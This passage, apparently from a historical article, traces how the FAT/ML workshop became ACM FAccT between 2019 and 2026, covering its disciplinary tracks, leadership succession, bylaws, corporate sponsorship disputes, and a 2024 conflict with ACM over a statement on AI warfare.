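The conference also joined ACM in 2019. Dudy and colleagues call it an ACM conference from 2018, but the historical note on ACM FAccT's *Press Release* (2018) gives 2019. Its papers now went into the ACM Digital Library, an archive that computer scientists already used. The call for papers gives no reason for the move, which was an odd choice for a conference trying to become less focused on computing, since ACM is a computing society. In 2018 the organisers had described FAT* as "international and interdisciplinary". In the call for 2020, ACM FAccT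 described it as "an international computer science conference with a cross-disciplinary focus", and it still uses nearly the same words in 2026.

The organisers made larger changes for the 2020 conference in Barcelona. They replaced the six topics, most of which were in computer science, with five tracks: computer science, law, social sciences and humanities, practice and experience, and education.

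Maya Ganesh (2019), a member of the social-science track's committee, explained the reason for the track in *Look out for the FAT*2020 CfP*. Ganesh wrote that the conference was changing "in response to critical scholarship" from the social sciences, which had argued that fairness needs "more than just a computational tweak". Ganesh also warned that readers of earlier years' papers "might feel this is not for them", but urged them to submit anyway.

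With separate tracks, each field may end up reading only its own papers. To counter this, the organisers sent papers that had received good reviews to one more reviewer, from a different track. A lawyer could then point out, for example, that an algorithm rested on a misreading of discrimination law. The extra reviewer never saw papers that their own field disliked, so couldn't rescue them.

The call had become narrower in one respect. In 2018 the organisers had asked for "position and policy papers", but for 2020 they excluded position papers from the technical programme and suggested that authors propose a tutorial instead. This fits poorly with the effort to attract the humanities, where much work argues for a position.

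The organisers added sessions called CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency) to make more room for argument. Venkatasubramanian chaired them with Seda Gürses of TU Delft and Seeta Peña Gangadharan of the London School of Economics. In their call for proposals, which AlgorithmWatch's *CRAFT* reproduces in full, the chairs acknowledged that the field's success had "attracted much critique" and asked for sessions on its "blind spots, omissions, or alternative possibilities". They invited journalists, campaigners, artists and public officials as well as academics, and suggested debates, exhibitions and site visits in place of lectures. One person from the relevant area and one from outside it would judge each proposal.

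The chairs also asked how computer science could help draw "red-lines" for machine-learning systems. Venkatasubramanian had just co-written the paper on the five traps, and CRAFT brought its warning about solutionism into the programme with a Barcelona session called "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy".

Hongsup Shin (2020), who had attended all three conferences, compared the 2020 one with the earlier two in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*. Shin enjoyed the CRAFT sessions, including one on disability, and approved of the new tracks. But speakers in the main programme had only eight minutes each, and some computer scientists filled theirs with equations that much of the audience couldn't follow. The closing town-hall meeting left hardly any time for questions. Shin also wanted the organisers to bring in more people from the companies that researchers criticised, so that they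 would have to answer for their systems.

The organisers had announced at the 2019 conference that the name would change too. They replaced FAT* with FAccT after a year-long process that included community suggestions and, according to ACM FAccT's list of common questions, extensive checks. ACM FAccT said the change was "to support greater inclusion", presumably because "fat" is also an insult.

The conference's historical note places the name change immediately after the 2020 meeting, while ACM FAccT's *FAccT Conference By-Laws* (2023) gives 25 January 2020, two days before the meeting opened. Most likely, the change was settled on the 25th and the Barcelona meeting kept the name already on its programme. The new acronym stands for the same three values as the old one, without Benthall's "J" or Veale's "R".

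### How far the conference broadened

The published papers are better evidence of what the conference covered than the new tracks, which show what the organisers wanted. For *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues read and labelled all 224 papers and abstracts in the proceedings from 2018 to 2021. They classed 61.3% as science and engineering, 29.7% as humanities, social science or arts, and 9.9% as law. Fairness was a topic in 69% of them, and transparency and accountability in 26% each. The figures add up to more than 100% because a paper could have several labels.

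These percentages cover all four years together, so they can't show a trend. To look for one, Laufer and colleagues ran the 186 full-length papers through a program that groups words that tend to occur together. Legal, social-science and ethical themes became more prominent over the period, and accountability did so every year, but machine learning and fairness still dominated at the end.

The kind of fairness researchers studied had changed less. Most fairness papers were about unequal outcomes between groups, and few were about fair procedures. Work on accountability mainly proposed auditing tools or industry standards and included little about regulation. Of the 75 papers that used an existing dataset, 14 used the Adult Income records and 8 used the German credit records, both of which Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and their co-authors had used in 2014. Reusing familiar data makes methods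 easier to compare, but researchers who do it for years learn little about new settings.

Laufer and colleagues also emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. On average, they gave the conference 3.95 out of 5 for exposing people to other disciplines, but 3.11 for the effect of mixed backgrounds on the quality of reviewing. One respondent couldn't remember any paper unrelated to machine learning. Others complained instead that people at the conference spoke of engineers with "true disdain" or only ever criticised. The respondents were few and self-selected, so the survey can't show how common either view was. It does show that by then the organisers were hearing both that the conference had changed too little and that it had changed too much.

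Relations between the disciplines looked better in a later poll. In the summer of 2025, Dudy and colleagues had 128 people vote online on 59 short statements about the conference, most of them from a CRAFT session. A majority agreed that the conference was doing well at respectful exchange across disciplines. This is weak evidence, because the voters were volunteers and agreed roughly three times as often as they disagreed.

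They were more willing to admit that the conference leaned towards the United States and the West, as some of the 2022 respondents had also complained. One participant proposed local meetups in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region for people who couldn't attend because of visa problems. Of those who voted on the proposal, 71% agreed and the rest passed.

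## Handing on the leadership, 2019 to 2026

Barocas, Friedler and Wilson held the conference's three senior posts for one year. For the 2019 meeting in Atlanta, FAccT's committee page lists Jamie Morgenstern and danah boyd as general chairs and Alexandra Chouldechova and Fernando Diaz as program chairs. Several of the workshop's organisers took supporting jobs. Barocas and Kristian Lum looked for sponsors, and Venkatasubramanian and Maarten de Rijke organised the doctoral consortium, a session for PhD students. Hardt was one of four chairs of the track on statistics and machine learning, and Kroll reviewed papers. The page doesn't list Wallach.

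They still had control, however. A seven-member Executive Committee made the long-term decisions, and Barocas, Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and Wilson held four of the seats. Lum, Timnit Gebru and Brent Hecht held the other three.

### Who left, and who came back

Mireille Hildebrandt and Carlos Castillo were general chairs in 2020, according to the Barcelona programme of FAT* (2020). Madeleine Clare Elish, William Isaac and Richard Zemel took over for the 2021 online conference. In their welcome messages, that year's chairs thanked dozens of organisers by name, none of whom had organised FAT/ML. The work had also become too much for a small group of friends. FAccT (2021) reports 328 submissions, up from 162 two years earlier, and 232 people on the program committee.

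The Executive Committee changed more slowly. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) places Wilson on it when the 2021 conference accepted a paper of his. All seven members from 2019 had left by July 2023, when *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) listed the committee. Friedler, one of the seven, later returned and is among the eight members listed for the 2026 conference in Montreal, where FAT/ML began (FAccT, 2026).

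| Year | Executive Committee |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Barocas, Friedler, Gebru, Hecht, Lum, Venkatasubramanian, Wilson |
| July 2023 | Castillo, Chouldechova, Maria De-Arteaga, Michael Ekstrand, Elish, Seth Lazar |
| 2026 | Maria Antoniak, Asia Biega, Sarah Brown, Friedler, Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, Piotr Sapiezynski, Jenn Wortman Vaughan, Meg Young |

FAccT's organisation page seems to contradict the last row, because it thanks Friedler and Brown as *previous* members. Most of that list is in alphabetical order by first name, and Friedler is in this part with the other members from 2019. Friedler's entry therefore almost certainly refers to an earlier term, which would mean Friedler has served twice. Brown is one of six people listed above the alphabetical part, who were apparently added later. Brown may have left after the 2026 list went up, or may also have served twice.

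Several of the others moved to the Steering Committee, the larger advisory body. Microsoft listed Barocas and Wallach as members in 2022, and Wilson was a member in 2023. By the summer of 2026 they had left that committee too. None of the 38 people on FAccT's list, which includes members who joined on 29 June 2026, was a FAT/ML organiser.

### The rules they left behind

The 2019 Executive Committee agreed a Strategic Plan on 15 January of that year, and the Steering Committee ratified it on the 31st. With four of the seven seats, people from the founding circle therefore had a large say in what their successors were supposed to do. FAccT (2019) set out eight goals:

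1. Be a top-tier place to publish.
2. Be a home for computer scientists and for the other disciplines the field needs.
3. Be open-minded about topics without losing focus.
4. Lead on diversity and inclusion.
5. Keep the conference's governance independent.
6. Grow responsibly.
7. Respect the gravity of the subject.
8. Avoid becoming an island cut off from the rest of computer science.

The third goal excluded work that didn't engage deeply with the social side of a problem, as well as work on "purely hypothetical" problems. A paper that presented a better algorithm for balancing error rates but didn't discuss who would use it no longer qualified, though FAT/ML's calls had invited much the same kind of work.

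The bylaws followed on 8 January 2020, and the Steering Committee has amended them three times since. ACM FAccT's current version gives the Executive Committee the power of an executive board and says it should have seven to nine members. The committee runs the selection of general chairs, who apply about two years ahead and propose a location for the conference. The Steering Committee votes on each bid, and if more than one passes, the Executive Committee makes the final choice. The Executive Committee then picks program chairs together with the general chairs and the diversity chairs, and it can remove any of these chairs by a two-thirds vote.

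New members join the Executive Committee in two ways. Each year it invites at least one of that year's chairs, and it nominates others, whom the Steering Committee must approve. The committee therefore largely chooses its own successors, which preserves experience but makes it hard for a critic to join without the current members' approval. The Steering Committee is easier to join, because anyone in the community can nominate themselves or someone else, and a small group drawn from both committees chooses the members.

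Term limits prevent anyone from staying permanently. Steering Committee members can serve two consecutive two-year terms. Executive Committee members serve one term. The organisation page still lists that term as two years, although a vote in July 2022 raised the limit to three. The bylaws don't mention a second term after a gap like Friedler's, though they allow extra members "to fill specific needs".

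### Company money

The fifth goal was to remain "an independent conference not beholden to anyone". In 2019, when Barocas and Lum ran sponsorship, the sponsors included six foundations as well as DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, Spotify and Twitter. Companies whose products the researchers studied helped pay for the meeting.

Google's sponsorship became awkward in December 2020, when the company fired Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, after a dispute partly about a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. In February 2021 Google also fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who was then a program chair of FAccT. A little over a week later, the Executive Committee suspended Google's sponsorship. Venkatasubramanian first announced the suspension on Twitter, and Ekstrand, the sponsorship co-chair, then confirmed it, according to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research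 conference suspends Google sponsorship* (2021). Ekstrand told Inside Higher Ed (2021) that the committee had decided to "pause" the relationship while it revisited its policy.

The suspension had limits. DeepMind, which Google's parent company also owns, remained a sponsor, and Elish, one of the general chairs, worked at Google Research. The conference accepted Gebru's disputed paper that same week, so Google's sponsorship hadn't prevented its acceptance.

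Young and colleagues made the fullest case against the arrangement in a paper they presented at FAccT in 2022. They argued that companies sponsor and attend the conference to certify their commitment to ethics, while people harmed by the companies' products get little chance to speak there. Their main example was the paper by Wilson, who had led an audit of Pymetrics. The company sells software that screens job applicants by comparing their results on short tests with those of an employer's successful staff.

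Pymetrics had given Wilson's team access to its source code, which outside auditors don't normally see. But it also paid their university and set the scope of the audit. Four of the eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. Wilson's team found that the software satisfied the 80% rule, the test of disparate impact that Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had started from in 2014. Pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited".

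Young and colleagues acknowledged that the published paper disclosed all this, but objected that reviewers may not have known, because authors' names were hidden and the conference didn't yet require full funding disclosures at that stage. They also doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. That suspicion is fair, since reviews of drug trials have repeatedly found that company-funded studies favour the company's product. But Young and colleagues didn't show that the audit was wrong or that Wilson's seat on the Executive Committee had helped the paper through review.

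They also cited evidence about who took part. At least nine members of the Steering Committee gave a technology company as their affiliation, and nobody on the Executive Committee came primarily from a civil-rights or activist group. In Barcelona, Facebook had held a reception in a restaurant resembling a wine cave, and Google's AI ethics team had rented a flower shop for a CRAFT event, a fair for home-made magazines. Young and colleagues nevertheless called the fair the conference's most successful attempt so far to feature activists.

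They wanted a registry of research funding for the whole field, formal outreach to activists, and open debates in the main programme. They also disclosed that Young had been an intern at Microsoft Research and that all three knew the founder of a company that competed with Pymetrics.

### What independence would cost

The Executive Committee had already asked for a review of sponsorship and told the reviewers to seriously consider accepting money only from foundations. FAccT's page on its governing documents dates this group to 2023, but one of its members resigned in June 2022, so it must be older. Barocas and Hildebrandt wrote the report, and Ekstrand took part because of his office. Barocas was not an outsider. He had raised the money in 2019, and Microsoft, another sponsor, had listed him among its contributors to the 2022 conference.

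They published funding figures that Young and colleagues hadn't had. In 2022, sponsors gave $365,000, nearly half the cost of the conference, and companies provided 71% of that sponsorship. DeepMind, Sony AI, Amazon and the foundation Luminate gave $75,000 each. Registration fees brought in $187,000.

Barocas and Hildebrandt put the essential costs at $386,500, which left a gap of almost $200,000 without sponsors. But the items they named as essential add up to $336,500. The difference is the $50,000 spent on invited speakers, whom they described elsewhere as desirable but inessential. So the gap was closer to $150,000, and foundations had already given $105,000 that year. On these figures, the conference could probably have held a basic meeting without company money, but it would have struggled to keep the $190,000 in travel and accessibility grants, which helped students and people from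 poorer countries attend.

The choice was therefore partly between two of the plan's goals, independence and inclusion. Barocas and Hildebrandt listed six risks of sponsorship, including that it could distort research questions, lend sponsors respectability and leave the conference open to coercion. In favour of sponsorship, they argued that foundations are often funded by fortunes made in industry and invest in the same companies, and that an academic conference shouldn't compete with campaigners for foundation grants. They also compared sponsorship to a tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems. The comparison is weak because sponsors, unlike taxpayers, can stop paying if they dislike how the money is spent.

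The sponsorship rules also favour acceptance. A returning sponsor faces a vote only if two members of the Steering Committee object, and it is accepted unless a majority votes against it. Even so, members turned down Google and Meta in 2022. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that such votes punish whichever company has been in the news while similar companies are accepted, but they didn't think detailed criteria would help.

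In October 2023 the Steering Committee voted through a set of changes to the bylaws:

- The conference should publish each sponsor's contribution, what the sponsor got in return, and how the conference spent its money.
- Sponsorship chairs should aim to keep any single sponsor to 20% of the total raised.
- The Executive Committee can't appoint a second member from the same employer, or anyone from a for-profit company while another member works for one.
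- Steering Committee members must disclose their employers, funding and financial interests, as Executive Committee members already did.

The 20% limit barely affects sponsors. The four largest sponsors of 2022 had each given 20.5%, so at that year's total each would have had to give $2,000 less. Nothing limits the combined share from companies, which the critics had complained about.

The rule on appointments is now more demanding. In July 2023, two of the six Executive Committee members, Elish and Chouldechova, had ties to Google and Microsoft. In 2026 only Vaughan, of Microsoft Research, worked for a company. FAccT also now requires authors to disclose much more, including seats on advisory boards, travel money, donated equipment and any other interest that might lead a reasonable person to suspect influence.

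Disclosure lets readers see a conflict of interest, though it doesn't remove it. Lazar's entry in the Executive Committee's disclosures, which FAccT (2022) first published that April and later updated, includes research money from Google and OpenAI.

Two of the critics are also now in positions where they can press for more change. Young is on the Executive Committee, and Peaks Krafft, another of the three authors, has been on the Steering Committee since April 2023.

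### Speaking for the community

Later committees have made public statements on political events, though no such statement is known from the founders' time. In November 2022 the Executive Committee and the next year's general chairs declared solidarity with colleagues affected by the repression in Iran and the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. They connected both to the conference's subject, citing facial recognition used against women protesting in Iran and social-media companies' failure to stop incitement in Tigray. They signed as the committee and chairs, without giving individual names.

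The 2023 statement on AI harms did carry names. FAccT lists five Executive Committee members and more than 250 others as signatories. They welcomed the growing calls for AI policy and asked policymakers to act on existing research, because "we already have tools to help build a safer technological future". Elish isn't among the five, although the July 2023 review still counted her as a member. Friedler, Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and boyd signed as ordinary members of the community. Barocas, Hardt, Kroll, Scheidegger, Wallach and Wilson aren't on the list, but this is little evidence of their views, since anyone could sign and most people in the field didn't.

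The committee nearly lost its next conference over the third attempt. In April 2024 someone asked it to make a statement about Gaza, and on 24 May it issued one on AI warfare. After complaints, it withdrew the statement four days later, apologised, and published a new version that also called for an end to the Israeli invasion. The next day ACM told the committee that conferences were not allowed to make such statements. The committee added a note that it didn't speak for ACM, but in July ACM's chief executive, Vicki Hanson, said that ACM would not approve the 2025 conference until the committee took the statement down.

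With the Steering Committee's approval, FAccT (2024) removed the statement and replaced it with an account of the dispute. The committee had found no trace of ACM's policy before April 2024. It said the policy's original wording clearly didn't cover individual conferences, and that ACM changed the wording only on 21 June, almost a month after the first statement. It also saw some evidence that ACM was objecting to the opinion itself. The statement on Iran and Tigray is still on the website, which is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't prove it, because that statement is older than the policy.

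No sponsor is known to have exercised this kind of power over the conference. ACM could do so because FAccT was legally tied to it. In its account, the Executive Committee cites a document describing that relationship from May 2018, eight months before the promise of independence in the Strategic Plan. ACM had also made a one-off gift of $223,000 towards the 2022 budget, more than registration fees brought in. The Executive Committee said the Steering Committee would discuss leaving ACM or finding another legal backer. The outcome of that discussion isn't known, and in 2026 the conference still met as ACM FAccT.
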